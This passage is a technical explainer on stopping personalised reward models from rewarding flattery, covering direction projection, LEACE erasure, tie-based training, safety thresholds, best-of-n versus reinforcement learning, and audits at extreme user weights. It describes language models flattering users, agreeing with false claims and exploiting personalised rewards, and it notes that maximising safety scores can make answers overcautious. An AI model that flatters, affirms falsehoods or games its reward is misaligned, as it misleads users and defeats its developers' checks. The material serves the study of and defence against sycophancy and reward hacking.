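In the first row, praise has a weight of zero, but the user still gets much more of it. Subtracting 0.6 times the praise score prevents this, but also removes a fifth of the extra detail. In the last row, the user has doubled the weight on detail while the penalty has stayed the same, and some of the extra praise returns. A constant weight on praise therefore can't keep the amount of praise in the answers constant, so the developer has to make the penalty grow with each user's weight on detail.

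### Removing a direction from the features

If praise is spread over several axes, a developer can remove its direction from the reward model's internal vector before the model computes any axis scores. Let h be that vector and p a vector of length one pointing in the direction of praise. The projection is

h′ = h − (p · h) p

which leaves h′ with no component along p. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this on five ordinary reward models. To find the direction for length, they subtracted the average vector for concise correct answers to maths problems from the average for wordy correct ones, then scaled the result to length one.

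The projection reduced the models' biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. An older model had favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them so heavily that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer, and the projection reduced both errors. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 didn't fall significantly. But the projection worked less well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues suggest that such biases are entangled with signs of quality and with one another, so removing one direction may redirect the bias instead of eliminating it. The method is therefore least reliable for the kind of trait the company in this example wants to lock.

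In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) switch off sparse-autoencoder features instead. They compared 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one in plain text, and found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting. Switching these off in six reward models raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of a benchmark, where models that rely on style do badly. Most of the formatting features were in the first few layers, which suggests that formatting is fairly simple to isolate, but it is also the trait a company has least reason to lock.

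Even a perfect projection doesn't solve the problem if traits are correlated. If h contains only a detail score and a praise score, removing the praise direction leaves the detail score unchanged. The detail score still correlates at 0.6 with praise, so best-of-16 would again pick answers with 1.06 standard deviations more praise.

### Erasure based on covariance

*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", removes everything in the vector that varies linearly with a trait, while changing the vector as little as possible. The method rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions and the coordinates are uncorrelated, projects out the direction associated with the trait, and reverses the rescaling. For a single trait, this comes to

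h′ = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where μ is the average of h, Σ is its covariance matrix, and c lists the covariance of each coordinate with the trait. In the two-score example, c is (0.6, 1), and the detail score becomes detail − 0.6 × praise, measured from the average. This is the subtraction from the second row of the table, and because it changes the detail score itself, it automatically grows with the user's weight.

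After LEACE erases flattery, flattering and plain answers have the same average vector, and no linear classifier can detect flattery better than a constant guess. In a personalised reward model, each user's reward is a weighted sum of axis scores, so if a developer applies LEACE to those scores, no choice of user weights can give flattering answers a higher average reward than plain ones, at least on the data used to fit the erasure.

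The guarantee doesn't cover non-linear traces. Suppose plain answers score 0 on some coordinate, while flattering ones score −1 or +1 equally often. The averages match, but a later layer that squares the coordinate can identify every flattering answer. Erasing the trait just before the final weighted sum avoids this, but a difference in spread can still favour flattery under best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring answer. Suppose half of all answers are flattering, and both kinds have an average reward of 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for flattering answers and 1 for plain ones. About 87% of the answers with a reward above 2 are then flattering. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-n makes a trait more common when the trait covaries with q^(n−1), where q is the share of answers that score no higher than the one in question. For large n, this covariance depends almost entirely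 on the highest-scoring answers.

Erasure also requires choosing whether "fixed" means that a score is uncorrelated with praise overall or that it ignores praise when answers are equally detailed. The score detail − 0.6 × praise has no overall correlation with praise, but between two equally detailed answers it favours the less flattering one, so a user who turns up detail also turns up an aversion to praise. The unadjusted detail score treats those two answers equally, but choosing by it brings more praise overall. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when two yes-or-no traits are associated, no linear method can hide one of them both overall and within each level of the other without also destroying the linear signal for the other trait.

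They tested this on image embeddings, using 85 pairs of face attributes and a set of chest X-rays. After LEACE erased one attribute, it could still be detected among images that shared the other attribute. A variant that erases the attribute within each of these groups recovered most of the accuracy that X-ray diagnosis had lost under LEACE. For praise, a company worried about how much flattery reaches users would want LEACE, while one that only wants equally detailed answers to be scored alike, however much praise they contain, would want the variant.

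### Correcting the training pairs

A developer can also try to prevent the reward model from learning about praise. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerated an unwanted trait. On average, this reduced the gap between how often reward models and people favoured the exaggerated version, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. General accuracy barely changed, but disagreement about flattery increased. *RewardExplainer* proposes the same kind of training for traits that its explanation method discovers.

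Always putting the trait in the rejected answer teaches a model to dislike it. To teach indifference, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted trait. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where m is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m is 0, and rises to 1.13 when m is 2 in either direction. A tie on which the model is already indifferent teaches it nothing, so the researchers pick the ties with the largest differences. In their experiments, this reduced reliance on the unwanted trait about as much as randomly chosen ties did, with fewer of them.

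Moya and colleagues distinguish two ways a model comes to rely on a trait. Chosen answers may have more of the trait on average, or the trait may be correlated with something people do care about. More data of the same kind fixes neither problem. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds pairs that favour the opposite style, but notes that cancelling the average difference doesn't remove the effect of the correlation.

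None of these debiasing experiments used a personalised reward model. In such a model, two tied answers would need equal rewards for every user, which generally requires equal scores on every axis. The axes would then no longer encode praise, and the developer could add back a fixed amount of it as a hand-built term. Detailed answers would still tend to be more flattering, because retraining the reward model doesn't change what the language model writes.

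### A minimum score before taste counts

A minimum score protects safety and accuracy better than a weight does, because a user cannot offset a failed check by putting more weight on another dimension, such as detail. The system discards every candidate whose safety score is below a threshold, then uses the personal reward to choose among the rest. If no candidate passes, the system can refuse or generate more.

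*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds of this kind to secondary goals such as harmlessness. With a safety reward that ran from −36 to 0, about 90% of answers above −12 were harmless. The other 10% matter more when users can set weights that favour them. If each of 16 passing candidates had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, at least one would be harmful 81% of the time, and a user whose weights favoured harmful answers would receive it. Raising the threshold would help, but *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) warns that maximising safety scores can make answers overcautious, and acknowledges that its own threshold method depends on the quality of the safety reward model.

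*One Adapts to Any* proposes a shared safety filter for personalised rewards. A filter for accuracy could likewise block flattering falsehoods, but it would let through compliments that are excessive but not false. A company would need to set a maximum praise score to limit those.

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for answers that agree with a user's false claim. It lowers the reward of these answers by just enough to stop training from making such agreement more common than in the starting model. If agreement adds 0.2 to the reward and the answers are otherwise equally good, the penalty is 0.2. The method needs a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement, and in a personalised model the penalty would have to differ between users.

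### Does best-of-n keep answers acceptable?

Barreto and colleagues argue that the language model is itself a safeguard. This holds whenever every candidate answer is acceptable, because the weights can only select among those candidates. But acceptable answers can still differ in how much praise they contain, so this safeguard can't fix the level of praise, or any other quality that varies by degree. The researchers' best-of-n tests also measured only how well the chosen answers suited simulated users, not whether they were accurate or ethical.

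Best-of-n can make any kind of answer, including an unacceptable one, at most n times as common as before, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the language model's answers is harmful, and a user's weights give harmful answers a reward 2 points higher than all others. Best-of-40 then returns a harmful answer 0.4% of the time. Under the formula for ideal reinforcement learning with β = 5, the odds of a harmful answer grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so 69% of answers are harmful.

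Errors in the personal reward make this worse. *One Adapts to Any* warns that models may exploit personalised rewards more easily, because these rewards are based on limited and possibly narrow feedback. Barreto and colleagues suggest passing a user's weights to methods that produce a whole adapted language model at once, but their safeguard argument would not automatically apply to those methods.

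### Testing at the permitted extremes

Movva and colleagues' experiment with paragraphs versus lists seems to be the only one that personalises a chosen feature while holding the others at shared weights. It tested only predictions of recorded choices, so it doesn't show what would happen to the other features in generated answers. There, a personal weight on prose could also change how often users see any trait that tends to accompany prose.

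To test whether a trait is locked, an auditor should set the adjustable weights to their permitted extremes, generate answers, and measure the trait in those answers. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, suppose the praise weight is fixed at zero and users can set the detail weight anywhere from −1 to 1. With best-of-16, users at the two extremes would get answers that differ by 2.1 standard deviations in praise. An auditor who checked only the praise weight would miss this difference.

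The test should use the same method of generating answers as the product, since a lock that holds under best-of-n may fail under reinforcement learning. Some prompts should invite the locked trait, such as a weak cover letter or a confident false claim. People or a separate grader should rate the praise, because the reward model's own score could miss the same kinds of praise in the test as in the product. The auditor should decide beforehand whether to count compliments per answer or per hundred words, since more detailed answers are usually longer.

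With several adjustable axes, the auditor needs to test combinations of settings. Six axes, each set to its minimum or maximum, give 64 combinations. The auditor should also test some settings in between, because the answer with the most praise may score highest only at a moderate weight on detail. Detecting a small leak takes many prompts. If praise varies independently between the answers at two settings, an auditor needs about 800 prompts, each answered at both settings, for a difference of 0.1 standard deviations to be twice its standard error.
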